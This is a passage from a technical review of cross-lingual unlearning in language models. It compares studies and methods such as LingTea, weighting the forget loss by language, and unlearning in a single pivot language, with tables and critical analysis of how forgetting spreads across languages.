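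Another of Lu and Koehn's figures weakens the inference. When asked in a low-resource language about true stories they had read only in English, the models gave 19% of their answers in the language of the false news, so a model can evidently answer in a language in which it never read the fact.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, examined which language models answer in after unlearning. They trained models on the details of 40 invented people in five languages, then used gradient ascent or gradient difference to unlearn some of those people in English. Afterwards Qwen2, a multilingual model from Alibaba, answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Its scores for matching the expected wording fell to zero in every language except Chinese. When ChatGPT judged the content instead, half of the answers about the forgotten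 people were still right.

That half uses few questions. Every score is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests two forgotten people with seven questions each. Some answers are also easy to guess, since gender has two possible values and religion three. Random guessing would get about a fifth of all the questions right.

The switching is unmistakable. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it happens because gradient ascent on English text lowers the probability of certain English words, and a multilingual model can satisfy that loss by giving the same answer in another language. Qwen2 did not switch when it had learned the facts only in English, and switching almost disappeared when Hwang and colleagues unlearned in all five training languages. The latter finding agrees with Lu and Koehn's result for the mix, which also covers every language in which the model learned the facts.

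Lu and Koehn's main measure is less vulnerable to switching, because GPT-4 looked for the content of the falsehood and did not compare wording.

### Why twenty languages might make things worse

Ten of the twenty languages have relatively large amounts of training text (Arabic, Bengali, Dutch, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish), and ten have little (Awadhi, Aymara, Bhojpuri, Dyula, Friulian, Kabyle, Kamba, Lingala, Luo and Tigrinya). None of the nine models had learned the fake news in any of these languages. Lu and Koehn doubled the number of forgetting articles and translated each into one of the twenty, chosen at random. Unlearning reduced false answers in the three of these languages they checked.

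Lu and Koehn's account based on answer languages doesn't predict the rise after unlearning in other languages. If the model answers English questions from knowledge in English, and questions in low-resource languages from knowledge in the acquisition language, then unlearning in Spanish or Kabyle should leave both sets of answers about the same. Lu and Koehn add that unlearning takes shortcuts and pushes the falsehoods into other languages instead of removing them. This describes the result but doesn't explain its cause.

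Language switching could be the missing mechanism. If unlearning in the twenty languages made the models more likely to answer in English or in the language of the fake news, they could produce falsehoods that they had previously failed to express in, say, Armenian. False answers would then become more common without the models having learned anything new. The effect could be large, since Xiang and colleagues raised a model's score on German questions by 61 points just by telling it to reply in English. Comparing the answer languages before and after the twenty-language run would test this explanation.

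The loss may also have contributed. If the true articles stayed in English, every step of the twenty-language run trained the model to recall the 100 stories in English, with no English forgetting articles to counteract this. Better recall of a story might also make its false version easier to elicit, especially when the question hints at it. The same reasoning would explain the small rise in English after unlearning in the acquisition language. Training on the true articles alone would show whether this happens.

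Because the languages were chosen at random, each of the twenty received few forgetting examples, about a tenth as many articles as English did in the English-only run. That is an average of one or two per story, depending on whether one uses the figure in the paper's main text or its appendix. By chance, any given language would get no article for between 13% and 36% of the stories. Having so few examples could explain weak forgetting, but it does not explain why false answers became more common.

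The ten languages with little training text could also have caused trouble. One of them, Dyula, is among the four that Skow and colleagues later excluded because of poor translations. Gradient ascent also gives text in such languages extra influence. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token and $z$ is the model's raw score for that token, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p.$$

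The update is larger when the model predicts the token badly ($1-p=0.95$ for $p=0.05$) than when it predicts it well ($0.1$ for $p=0.9$). Articles in Kabyle or Kamba would therefore produce large updates, and much of their effect would be to teach the model to avoid the language rather than the falsehood. This could encourage the model to switch to English, but Lu and Koehn did not test this by running the ten better-resourced languages separately.

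If Lu and Koehn used the same loss and the same random choice of languages for the broader mixes that worked, neither can cause the rise by itself. The twenty-language run lacked English and the acquisition language. A lack of related languages can't be the main problem, since the twenty include Dutch, Spanish, Polish and Hindi, which are related to German, French, Russian and Urdu. The poorly resourced languages could still be part of the cause, because Lu and Koehn don't list the languages in the successful mixes or give figures for them.

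In the twenty-language experiment, the models repeated the falsehoods more often in unrelated languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) later summarised this result as "degradation in unrelated languages", which could suggest that the models became worse in those languages generally. In that paper's own experiments on translated TOFU, by contrast, unlearning in several languages together improved forgetting in held-out languages.

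## Losses that give each language its own weight

In Lu and Koehn's twenty-language run, an article was as likely to be translated into Kabyle as into Spanish, although language models are trained on far more Spanish. A training loss can allow for such differences. LingTea, the method of Choi and colleagues, adjusts how a model is trained on the text it should retain, depending on how well it already predicts that text. Skow and colleagues instead weight the forgetting examples by language.

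### LingTea's two ways of retaining text

LingTea's forget loss is gradient ascent, averaged over the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ of a text. The retain loss mixes two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{LT}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retained text. $\mathcal{L}_{LT}$, the "language teaching" loss, treats the original model as a teacher. It is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions for each next token and the current model's, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they drift apart. The weight $\kappa$ is the average probability that the original model gives to the token that actually comes next:

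$$\kappa=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Copying the original model preserves its knowledge, but also its mistakes in languages it handles badly. For those languages, LingTea relies more on the text itself.

If the original model predicts a French sentence with an average probability of 0.6, the retain loss is $0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{LT}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}$. For a Swahili sentence with an average of 0.1, it is $0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{LT}+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{LM}$. For a single token, the mixed loss is lowest when the model gives the correct token a probability of $\kappa p_0+(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{LT}$ and $p_0$ is the original model's probability for that token. A typical token of the French sentence, with $p_0=0.6$, has a target of $0.6\times0.6+0.4=0.76$. A typical Swahili token, with $p_0=0.1$, has a target of $0.1\times0.1+0.9=0.91$. The retain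 loss therefore pushes the model to improve slightly in French and very substantially in Swahili, where it mostly teaches the model something new instead of preserving what it already knew.

Only the retain loss contains $\kappa$, and nothing in LingTea makes the model forget more strongly in one language than in another, although the name "language-adaptive unlearning" could suggest otherwise.

Choi and colleagues also write that the scheme gives "fine-grained control over individual tokens", but their formula averages over the whole sequence. Suppose a sentence has four tokens with original probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the last is a rare name. The average is 0.7, so every token gets a weight of 0.3 on ordinary training. Weighting each token separately would give the name 0.9. As written, LingTea sets its weights by sentence, and they differ between languages only to the extent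 that sentences in one language are harder to predict than those in another.

That link can be weak. The pretraining data of XGLM, one of the models in the experiments, contained 3,324 GB of English and 0.35 GB of Basque. Yet the larger XGLM model correctly predicted the next token of ordinary test sentences 38.5% of the time in English and 38.1% in Basque. These scores measure much the same ability as $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ probably differed little between the two languages. One possible reason is that the model splits long Basque words into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict after the first.

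### Alternating updates and random languages

The forget loss is meant to make some text less likely, while the retain loss is meant to make similar text more likely. LingTea alternates between an update on forgetting examples and an update on retained examples instead of adding the two losses in a single step, because Choi and colleagues expected alternating to be more stable.

LingTea also picks a language at random for each example. With 32 forgetting examples in a batch and ten languages, each language supplies about three on average. A step takes roughly as much compute as a step in one language, whereas unlearning the languages one after another would take ten runs.

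On average, this sampling gives the same gradient as an equal-weight sum over all the languages. It still requires every translation, and in a short run some examples never appear in some languages. For example, after ten passes through the forget set, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that a given sentence has not appeared in Telugu.

### What LingTea forgot

Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on two collections of parallel text. They used ten languages from FLORES-200: English, five high-resource languages (French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese) and four low-resource ones (Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili). They used nine languages from BMLAMA-53, a set of simple facts in fill-in-the-blank form. Each forget set had 32 items, and each retain set had between 32 and 128. The models were Meta's XGLM and the BigScience project's BLOOM, each in two sizes, with about half a billion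 and about three billion parameters. All scores are averages of three runs.

For FLORES, the main measure is memorization accuracy, the percentage of tokens for which the model's top guess is right given the correct preceding text. The table shows this accuracy on the forget set for BLOOM-3B, the larger BLOOM model, and its perplexity on other FLORES sentences, where a rise is a sign of damage.

| Method | Forget set, English | Forget set, high-resource | Forget set, low-resource | Test perplexity, English | Test perplexity, low-resource |
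|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 42.7 | 154.9 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set | 25.5 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 54.5 | 311.8 |
| Task vectors | 28.7 | 27.9 | 20.0 | 42.8 | 168.7 |
| Gradient ascent with copying of the original model | 21.3 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 334.8 | 785.1 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 51.0 | 233.0 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 49.5 | 162.0 |

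The task-vector method trains one copy of the model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then subtracts the first copy's parameter changes and adds the second's. The two gradient-ascent baselines use LingTea's retain loss with $\kappa$ fixed at its extremes, 0 and 1.

Of the methods that handle all ten languages together, LingTea scores lowest in English and in the high-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, gradient ascent with ordinary retain training scores lower than LingTea, 15.0 against 17.0, but it doubles the perplexity there, while LingTea raises it by half. LingTea might have matched the 15.0 if it had been allowed to raise perplexity as much. The tradeoff is more extreme on XGLM-2.9B, where the gradient ascent baseline scores 22.3 and LingTea 23.1, but the baseline's low-resource test perplexity is 6,934, compared with 173 for LingTea.

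LingTea was motivated by the danger of questions in low-resource languages, but it cut the English score by half and the low-resource score by only 37%. In Telugu, the score fell only from 28.1 to 20.3. The baseline cut the low-resource score more than the English score, by 45% compared with 29%.

Unlearning one language at a time produced much more forgetting, particularly in the low-resource languages. Choi and colleagues call these runs the "Oracle", but they are LingTea applied to each language separately, not a retain-only reference model. If each run started from the original model, the scores of 13.8 and 9.2 come from different models, and no single model reaches both.

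### Were the sentences memorized in the first place?

Before unlearning, BLOOM-3B scored 35.8 on the 32 English forget sentences and 36.6 on the 1,012 English test sentences, so there is no sign that it knew the forget sentences better than similar sentences. Choi and colleagues had no access to the models' real training data, so they made their own forget set from general text. Unlike the TOFU experiments, they did not train the models on the forget set first.

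A model that had never seen the 32 sentences would therefore probably score about 36. A drop to 17.8 suppresses the sentences below the level of unseen text, which does not count as forgetting by the retain-only standard. The perplexities are even further from that standard. On the English forget sentences, BLOOM-3B's perplexity rose from 42 to about 21 million, higher than it would be for almost any ordinary text. The experiment is a fair test of how far a method can suppress chosen sentences in ten languages while sparing similar ones, but it provides little evidence about removing something a model has really learned.

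The BMLAMA facts are closer to real knowledge, because the models learned them in pretraining. Each is a sentence with the answer left blank, such as "Paris is the capital of" without the country. BLOOM-3B ranked the right answer first for 50.0% of the English forget facts, or 16 of 32. LingTea reduced this to 19.8%, and reduced the figure for the high-resource languages from 24.4% to 6.3%. Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training reduced the English figure further, to 16.7%, but accuracy on other English facts also fell, from 46.6% to 40.8%. With LingTea, that accuracy was 47.1%.

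In the high-resource languages, LingTea raised accuracy on the other facts from 26.8% to 32.0%. BLOOM probably learned the format of the test from the retain examples, rather than new geography. Such gains can hide damage, because a model that has lost some knowledge but become better at the test may show no net loss.

LingTea failed in one case, the English forget facts in the smaller XGLM model. It lowered accuracy on them only from 28.1% to 25.0%, a drop of about one ninth, while unlearning in English alone lowered it to 5.2%. Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that choosing some languages more often than others might help, which would in effect weight forgetting by language.

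### Does adapting the weight help?

Choi and colleagues tested whether $\kappa$ needs to adapt by running BLOOM-3B on FLORES with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for every sentence. The adaptive version had the lowest memorization accuracy on the forget set in English and in both groups of other languages, and its accuracy on the test sentences was competitive.

This supports letting $\kappa$ vary, but accuracy on the test sentences is a crude measure of damage. The baseline that only copies the original model scored 35.5 on English test sentences, the same as LingTea, though its perplexity was more than six times as high. The comparison may therefore miss harm that a fixed $\kappa$ caused or avoided.

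The comparison also doesn't show whether LingTea's advantage comes from differences between languages. The adaptive $\kappa$ varies between sentences in the same language as well as between languages. Giving every sentence the average $\kappa$ of its language would separate the two effects. If most of the advantage disappeared, LingTea would be a good method for sentences of mixed difficulty, and would probably help in a single language as well.

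To check for wider damage, Choi and colleagues ran the two larger models on five multilingual tests of reasoning and language understanding. No score fell by more than 2.0 points. The largest fall was on PAWS-X, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. BLOOM-3B scored 50.4% on that test before unlearning, about the same as guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

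All these results are from 2024 and used models with at most three billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards. The tests covered only languages used for unlearning, so they don't show whether LingTea's forgetting spreads to other languages. Hwang and colleagues have since run LingTea on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, where it ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons on the training languages and in a larger share of comparisons on languages left out of training.

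### Weights on the forget loss

Skow and colleagues weight the forgetting loss by language. They assume that forgetting examples are available in only a few languages, which have already been chosen. Equal weights might leave one of the other languages poorly covered, so they look for the weights that most improve coverage of the worst-covered language.

To predict where forgetting will spread, they use harmless examples from the retain set, translated into all the languages. For each example, they compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on the answer, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to change that answer's probability. They do this in an unlearning language $s$ and a held-out language $t$, separately for each of the model's $B$ decoder blocks, and measure how well the two directions agree:

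$$C_{s,t}=\frac{1}{nB}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max\left(0,\cos(g_{i,s,b},\,g_{i,t,b})\right).$$

Here $g_{i,s,b}$ is the gradient for example $i$ in language $s$ at block $b$, and $n$ is the number of examples. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Negative values count as 0. If changing a Chinese answer and changing its Japanese translation require similar updates, forgetting in Chinese should carry over to Japanese. The method needs harmless examples in Japanese but no forgetting examples in that language.

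The coverage of a held-out language is its average agreement with the unlearning languages, using their weights $w_s$. Skow and colleagues choose the weights that make the lowest coverage as high as possible:

$$\max_{w}\;\min_{t}\;\sum_{s} w_s\,C_{s,t},\qquad 0.20\le w_s\le 0.45,\quad \sum_s w_s=1.$$

Here is an invented case with English, Arabic and Chinese as the unlearning languages:

| Held-out language | Agreement with English | Agreement with Arabic | Agreement with Chinese | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, best weights |
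|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Russian | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.225 |

With equal weights, Japanese has the worst coverage. The best weights are 0.35 for English, 0.20 for Arabic and 0.45 for Chinese, which improve coverage for Japanese and reduce it slightly for Russian and Spanish. Training then multiplies the forget loss of each example by the number of unlearning languages times the weight of its language, here 1.05, 0.60 and 1.35. The retain loss does not change. Choosing languages at random with the original weights as probabilities, as Choi and colleagues suggested, would have the same effect on the average forgetting gradient.

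### Less leakage, and sometimes more gibberish

Skow and colleagues tested the weights on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models had learned TOFU facts in six languages (English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese) and unlearned them in three with SimNPO, leaving three acquisition languages held out. Another language model judged whether the answers disclosed the facts. Full leakage is the percentage of answers that disclosed everything in the correct answer. The figures are averages over three training orders.

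| Model and unlearning languages | Weights | Full leakage, all six languages | Full leakage, held-out languages | Retained facts recovered | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English, Arabic, Chinese | Equal | 34.44 | 39.00 | 80.56 | 0.63 |
| | Calculated | 25.65 | 29.59 | 81.44 | 0.43 |
| Llama: English, Arabic, Japanese | Equal | 31.76 | 42.59 | 85.78 | 5.69 |
| | Calculated | 26.33 | 37.00 | 87.33 | 18.48 |
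| Qwen: English, Arabic, Japanese | Equal | 34.33 | 41.33 | 82.78 | 2.26 |
| | Calculated | 29.61 | 35.70 | 83.78 | 3.91 |
| | English-heavy | 31.67 | 38.85 | 80.67 | 3.11 |
| | Arabic and Japanese swapped | 30.94 | 36.70 | 85.00 | 2.17 |

With English, Arabic and Chinese, the calculated weights cut Qwen's leakage by about a quarter with no visible side effects, but almost three in ten answers in the held-out languages still revealed the full fact.

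Most of Llama's improvement may not be real. If gibberish never discloses a fact in full, then 33.7% of Llama's readable answers leaked with equal weights and 32.3% with the calculated weights, so leakage fell mainly because the model produced fewer readable answers. The increase in gibberish was also uneven across languages. When each language counts equally in the averages, gibberish rose from about 11% to 31% of answers in the three unlearning languages, and from 0.5% to 6.4% in the held-out ones. Llama recovered slightly more of the retained facts than before, so that measure doesn't reveal the problem.

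### How much do the calculated weights contribute?

The last two rows of the table are controls. The English-heavy run skipped the calculation and gave English the maximum weight of 0.45 and Arabic and Japanese 0.275 each. The other control used the calculated weights but swapped those for Arabic and Japanese. If the gradients carry useful information about which language to emphasize, both controls should do clearly worse.

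The swapped weights did somewhat worse than the calculated weights. Across all six languages, they lowered leakage by 3.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the calculated weights and 2.7 for the English-heavy weights. In the held-out languages, which the calculation is meant to help, the swapped weights lowered leakage by 4.6 points and the calculated weights by 5.6. Models trained with the swapped weights also produced less gibberish and preserved more retained facts. A difference of about one point, from three training orders, is weak evidence that the calculation assigned the right weight to the right language. Skow and colleagues don't list the calculated weights, and if those for Arabic and Japanese were close, swapping them would change little.

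All three sets of unequal weights beat equal ones, which is odd. The stopping rule may partly explain this, because it ends a run only once the model has forgotten enough in every unlearning language. The model forgets slowly in a language with a low weight, which can prolong the run while it keeps forgetting in the others. Unequal weights could then lower leakage simply by making the run longer.

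The Qwen results with Chinese fit this explanation. Leakage in the three unlearning languages, calculated from the averages, fell from about 29.9% to 21.7%, nearly as much as in the held-out languages. Better coverage of Japanese, Russian and Spanish would not by itself reduce leakage in English, Arabic and Chinese, where the rule should have brought both runs to a similar degree of forgetting. Longer training would also account for Llama's gibberish. Comparing the number of steps in each run would largely settle the question, as would an equal-weight run as long as the weighted one.

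The controls cover only Qwen with English, Arabic and Japanese. There are none for the largest gain, which came with Chinese in place of Japanese, or for the Llama result. Skow and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish a weighting rule that works across models. Their main method keeps the weights equal and focuses on which languages to unlearn in.

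## Unlearning in one language and measuring the rest

Unlearning in a single pivot language takes the least work, because the developer relies on the effect to spread to other languages instead of translating the forget set. Three studies from 2026 measured how far it spreads: Xiang and colleagues across 5 languages, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues across 10, and Skow and colleagues across 174 language-script pairs. Forgetting in other languages ranged from none to nearly complete, depending on the languages, the model and the method. When a model had learned the facts in several languages, unlearning in a single pivot language never removed them from all of those languages.

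### A grid of five languages

Xiang and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU, one each in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They made each copy unlearn two of the 200 authors in one of the five languages, then asked the forget questions in all five. They repeated the unlearning with five random samples of authors and averaged the changes in score. Their judging model scored the answers and agreed with human readers on 89% of a sample.

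How much a drop means depends on the starting score. The Turkish-trained model scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, to 44, and the English score by 10 points, to 1, so the smaller drop was more complete. In these five models, most scores outside the acquisition language start below 17, so small drops there are weak evidence of how well forgetting spreads.

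Every model starts with a score of 82 or higher in its acquisition language. The table shows how that score changed for each model, with the starting score in brackets.

| Unlearning language | English-trained (93) | Chinese-trained (82) | German-trained (90) | Russian-trained (95) | Turkish-trained (99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90 | 0 | −41 | −10 | −55 |
| Chinese | −7 | −77 | −3 | −6 | −17 |
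| German | −17 | +2 | −86 | −11 | −29 |
| Russian | −13 | +2 | −10 | −90 | −16 |
| Turkish | −16 | +6 | −8 | −3 | −95 |

Unlearning in the acquisition language removed nearly everything. Unlearning in English removed about half of what the German-trained and Turkish-trained models knew, but little from the Russian-trained model and nothing from the Chinese-trained one. The 95% confidence intervals for these four results extend 3 to 8 points either way.

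The Turkish result is surprising because the model could barely answer in English, yet training it to refuse English questions removed more than half of its Turkish answers. General damage doesn't explain the loss, because the model's score on Turkish questions about the retained authors fell by only 2 points.

A deployed model may well have been trained on the same fact in several languages. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained another copy of Qwen in all five languages, and it scored at least 92 in each, which avoids the problem of low starting scores. Unlearning in English lowered its score by 88 points in English, but by 49 in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. A developer who tested only in English might have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

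Forgetting spread further in Gemma2-9B, which was tested in a single run. Unlearning in English removed 83 of 91 points from the Turkish-trained model, 79 of 95 from the German-trained one, 60 of 90 from the Russian-trained one and 42 of 91 from the Chinese-trained one. The languages rank in the same order as in Qwen, but the amounts are very different. When Gemma had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English removed only 11 of 90 points in Chinese.

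Gemma also shows more clearly how unlearning affects languages in which a model never learned the facts. After training in English alone, it scored 86 on German questions, 47 on Russian ones and 31 on Turkish ones. Unlearning in English removed 73, 40 and 29 of those points, or at least 85% of each score.

Unlearning in one language sometimes raised scores in another. When the Turkish-trained Gemma model was unlearned in Russian, its score on German questions rose from 18 to 48. This was a single run, so the rise could be due to chance, but Lu and Koehn also found that answers became easier to elicit after unlearning in other languages.

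### Script, family and amount of text

Xiang and colleagues chose the languages to separate the effects of script and language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They conclude that both matter and that forgetting spreads best between languages that share both.

Their evidence is much stronger for script than for language family. In the Qwen model trained in all five languages, unlearning in one of the three Latin-script languages lowered the score in another by 37 points on average, compared with 12 for all other pairs. The average drop was 16.5 points between Russian and its relatives English and German, and about 12 between Russian and the unrelated Chinese and Turkish. That difference is small given confidence intervals that often extend 8 points or more either way. Unlearning in English also removed at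 least as much in Turkish as in German, although only German is related to English.

Shared spellings of names may explain part of the script effect, because they give a Turkish question about an author some tokens in common with the English one. This would fit the Hindi experiment, in which forgetting carried over poorly between scripts.

Xiang and colleagues also argue that languages with a lot of pretraining text, such as English and Chinese, make better pivots. English was the best pivot in the model trained in all five languages, with an average drop of 30 points in the others. The average drop was 24 points with German as the pivot, about 20 with Turkish, and only 14 with Chinese. Chinese may be a poor pivot because none of the other languages uses its script, but five languages are too few to separate the effect of script from that of the amount of pretraining text.

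Some pairs looked strongly asymmetric when the two directions were measured in models trained in different languages. Unlearning in English removed 41 points from the German-trained model, while unlearning in German removed only 17 from the English-trained one. In the model trained in all five languages, the drops were 45 and 39 points, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap between English and Turkish also shrank, from 39 points to 17.

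### How forgetting reaches a language the model can't answer in

To explain the Turkish result, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a question in English activates much the same internal representation of the fact as a question in Turkish, even if the model can't express the answer in English. They tested this by telling each model to reply in its acquisition language, which should raise the score if the question had activated that representation.

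For English questions, this instruction raised the score by 33 points in the Turkish-trained and German-trained models, 20 in the Russian-trained one and 11 in the Chinese-trained one. Unlearning in English had removed 55, 41, 10 and 0 points from the same four models, so the two measures agree well for English. Across all 20 pairs of languages, the Pearson correlation between them was 0.50 and the rank correlation was 0.60.

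A correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The largest gain, 61 points for German questions to the English-trained model, is also a clear exception, because unlearning in German lowered that model's English score by only 17 points.

Xiang and colleagues then compared the model's activations for the same questions before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged in the later ones, where the model prepares its output. They conclude that unlearning mostly interferes with producing the answer and leaves the knowledge in place. Consistent with this, much of the suppressed knowledge could be recovered.

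The layer analysis alone is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, similar activations don't prove that the model is still retrieving the fact. A second analysis, which plotted the main directions of variation, separated the models before and after unlearning as early as layer 10 for Chinese questions. The explanation is also incomplete, because a model that had lost only the ability to produce the English words could still answer in Turkish. At least part of the change must therefore apply to both languages.

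### Ten languages in which the model learned the facts

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model from Cohere, on TOFU in all ten of their languages. The model had therefore also learned the data in the languages held out from unlearning. They then unlearned two authors in one language at a time, using gradient difference, NPO, or gradient difference with an added penalty for drifting from the original model.

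Before unlearning, the model gave the correct English answers an average probability of 0.98. Gradient difference reduced this to 0.00 when applied in English, 0.32 in French and 0.78 in Hindi. The retain-only reference model scored 0.09. Residual access was therefore about 0.26 after unlearning in French and 0.78 after Hindi, while unlearning in English pushed the probability below the reference model's.

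These probabilities are adjusted for length, so a value of 0.32 is roughly the average probability of each token, not the chance that the model gives the right answer. For an answer of 20 tokens, the probability of the exact sentence is $0.32^{20}$, or about one in ten billion. The same calculation gives less than 1% for a value of 0.78 and about 67% for 0.98. However, the model could express the same fact in other words, and most tokens in a sentence don't carry the fact. A lower value therefore shows that training disturbed the answer, but not whether the model would still reveal the fact.

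The next table shows residual access after unlearning in English, calculated from the published probabilities.

| Question and answer language | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Indonesian | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Korean | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
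| Hebrew | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Farsi | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

On average, the model kept half of its original access to the facts in the nine other languages with gradient difference, and more than four-fifths with NPO. This doesn't prove that forgetting spreads less with NPO, because every run made only five passes through the data, and NPO had not finished removing the facts in English by then. NPO also did less damage, leaving the probability of retained English answers at 0.96, compared with 0.74 for gradient difference.

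Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe the pattern across languages as largely independent of the method, because the grids for the three methods correlate at 0.77 to 0.92. The order of the languages in the table is similar in all three columns, but the amount of forgetting differs by method. For someone who wants to protect a Farsi speaker's data, the amount matters most.

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* reports the same incomplete spread for real facts. It tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B in ten languages, unlearning in one language at a time, with facts about events after the model's release, such as Hurricane Helene. When the model was supposed to forget a fact in one language and keep it in the others, the forgetting spread to languages that should have kept it. Unlearning in a pivot language can therefore be unreliable both for removing a fact from every language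 and for removing it from only one.

### Which similarity predicts the spread?

To find out which languages affect each other most, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues used three distance measures from URIEL, a database of language features. Syntactic distance compares grammar, inventory distance compares the sets of speech sounds, and phonological distance compares how sounds behave. Forgetting spread better between closer languages, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 for syntax, depending on the method, 0.22 to 0.30 for inventory and 0.12 to 0.17 for phonology.

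Syntax accounts for the most variation of the three, but still at most 16%. The reported significance is also overstated if the test treats the 90 pairs as independent, because each language appears in 18 of them.

They did not test script, which mattered most in the five-language study. Their gradient-difference results suggest it matters here too. Among English, French and Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, unlearning in one language reduced the probability of the answers in another to 0.29 on average. For all other pairs, the average was 0.62. Farsi and Arabic, which share a script but not a family, were also below that average, at 0.41 and 0.53.

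English, French and Indonesian also have the same basic word order, so results from these three alone can't separate the effect of script from that of syntax. The evidence from other languages is mixed. Turkish usually puts the verb last, unlike English, yet forgetting spread well from English to Turkish in the five-language study, which favours script. Japanese and Korean have similar grammar but different scripts, and unlearning in either one reduced the probability in the other to about 0.3, which favours syntax. However, English and Korean affected each other just as strongly, though they differ in script, family and word order. The ten-language study used only one pair of forgotten authors, so something particular to those two people could explain an odd result like this.

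The amount of text available in a language was a poor predictor of how well unlearning in it carried over to other languages. Arabic and Japanese are in the highest resource class, but unlearning in them left average probabilities of 0.68 and 0.66 in the other languages. Unlearning in Indonesian, which is two classes lower, left 0.54, about the same as French.

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also emphasize asymmetry, especially cases in which unlearning in a language with fewer resources affected English more than the reverse. With the added penalty, for example, the English probability fell to 0.19 after unlearning in Russian, while the Russian probability fell only to 0.35 after unlearning in English. They also cite French and English, but with plain gradient difference, the averages show that unlearning in English affected French slightly more than the reverse. The French probability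 fell to 0.24 after unlearning in English, and the English probability fell to 0.32 after unlearning in French.

The choice of pivot also affected general language ability. Unlearning in English raised perplexity on ordinary web text the least, by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages, and unlearning in Farsi raised it the most, by an average of 1.44. For four of the ten pivots, the most harmed language was not the pivot. Unlearning in Hindi, for example, harmed Farsi the most, so testing only the pivot can miss the worst damage.

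### Stereotypes spread more easily than facts

A single pivot language seemed to work much better for stereotypes. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues turned SeeGULL into multiple-choice questions, such as which of several people is wealthy when the question gives no information about them. The options are the stereotyped nationality, random other nationalities, and "Unknown". Unlearning in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages, with both gradient-based training and NPO.

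They attribute this to representations that the languages share. A simpler explanation is that the stereotype training taught the model to choose "Unknown" whenever it saw a question in that format. The model could do well this way because "Unknown" was always the right answer, and the same option was available in every language. To forget a TOFU fact, by contrast, the model has to make one particular answer less likely, and the loss doesn't specify what should replace it.

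Their own observations support this explanation. Without an extra penalty based on general questions, the model also started giving neutral answers to unrelated questions. Multiple-choice questions in the same format, but with a nationality as the correct answer, would show whether the model had lost the stereotype or just learned to avoid choosing.

The model probably learned the stereotypes from many texts during pretraining, while it learned the TOFU facts from a short round of fine-tuning. It was also more biased in some languages than in others before unlearning, which makes improvements hard to compare between languages.

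### One pivot and 173 other language-script pairs

Skow and colleagues mostly tested the easier case, in which the model had learned the facts only in the pivot. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Cohere's Tiny Aya in each of 27 languages, giving 81 models. They then applied SimNPO, RMU and gradient difference separately to each model, in the language it was trained in, which produced 243 unlearned models. Their stopping rule brought all the methods to a similar degree of forgetting in the pivot.

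The table shows how much of the original access each method removed. The last two columns cover cases where both the question and the answer are in another language.

| Method | Question and answer in the pivot | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
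| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |

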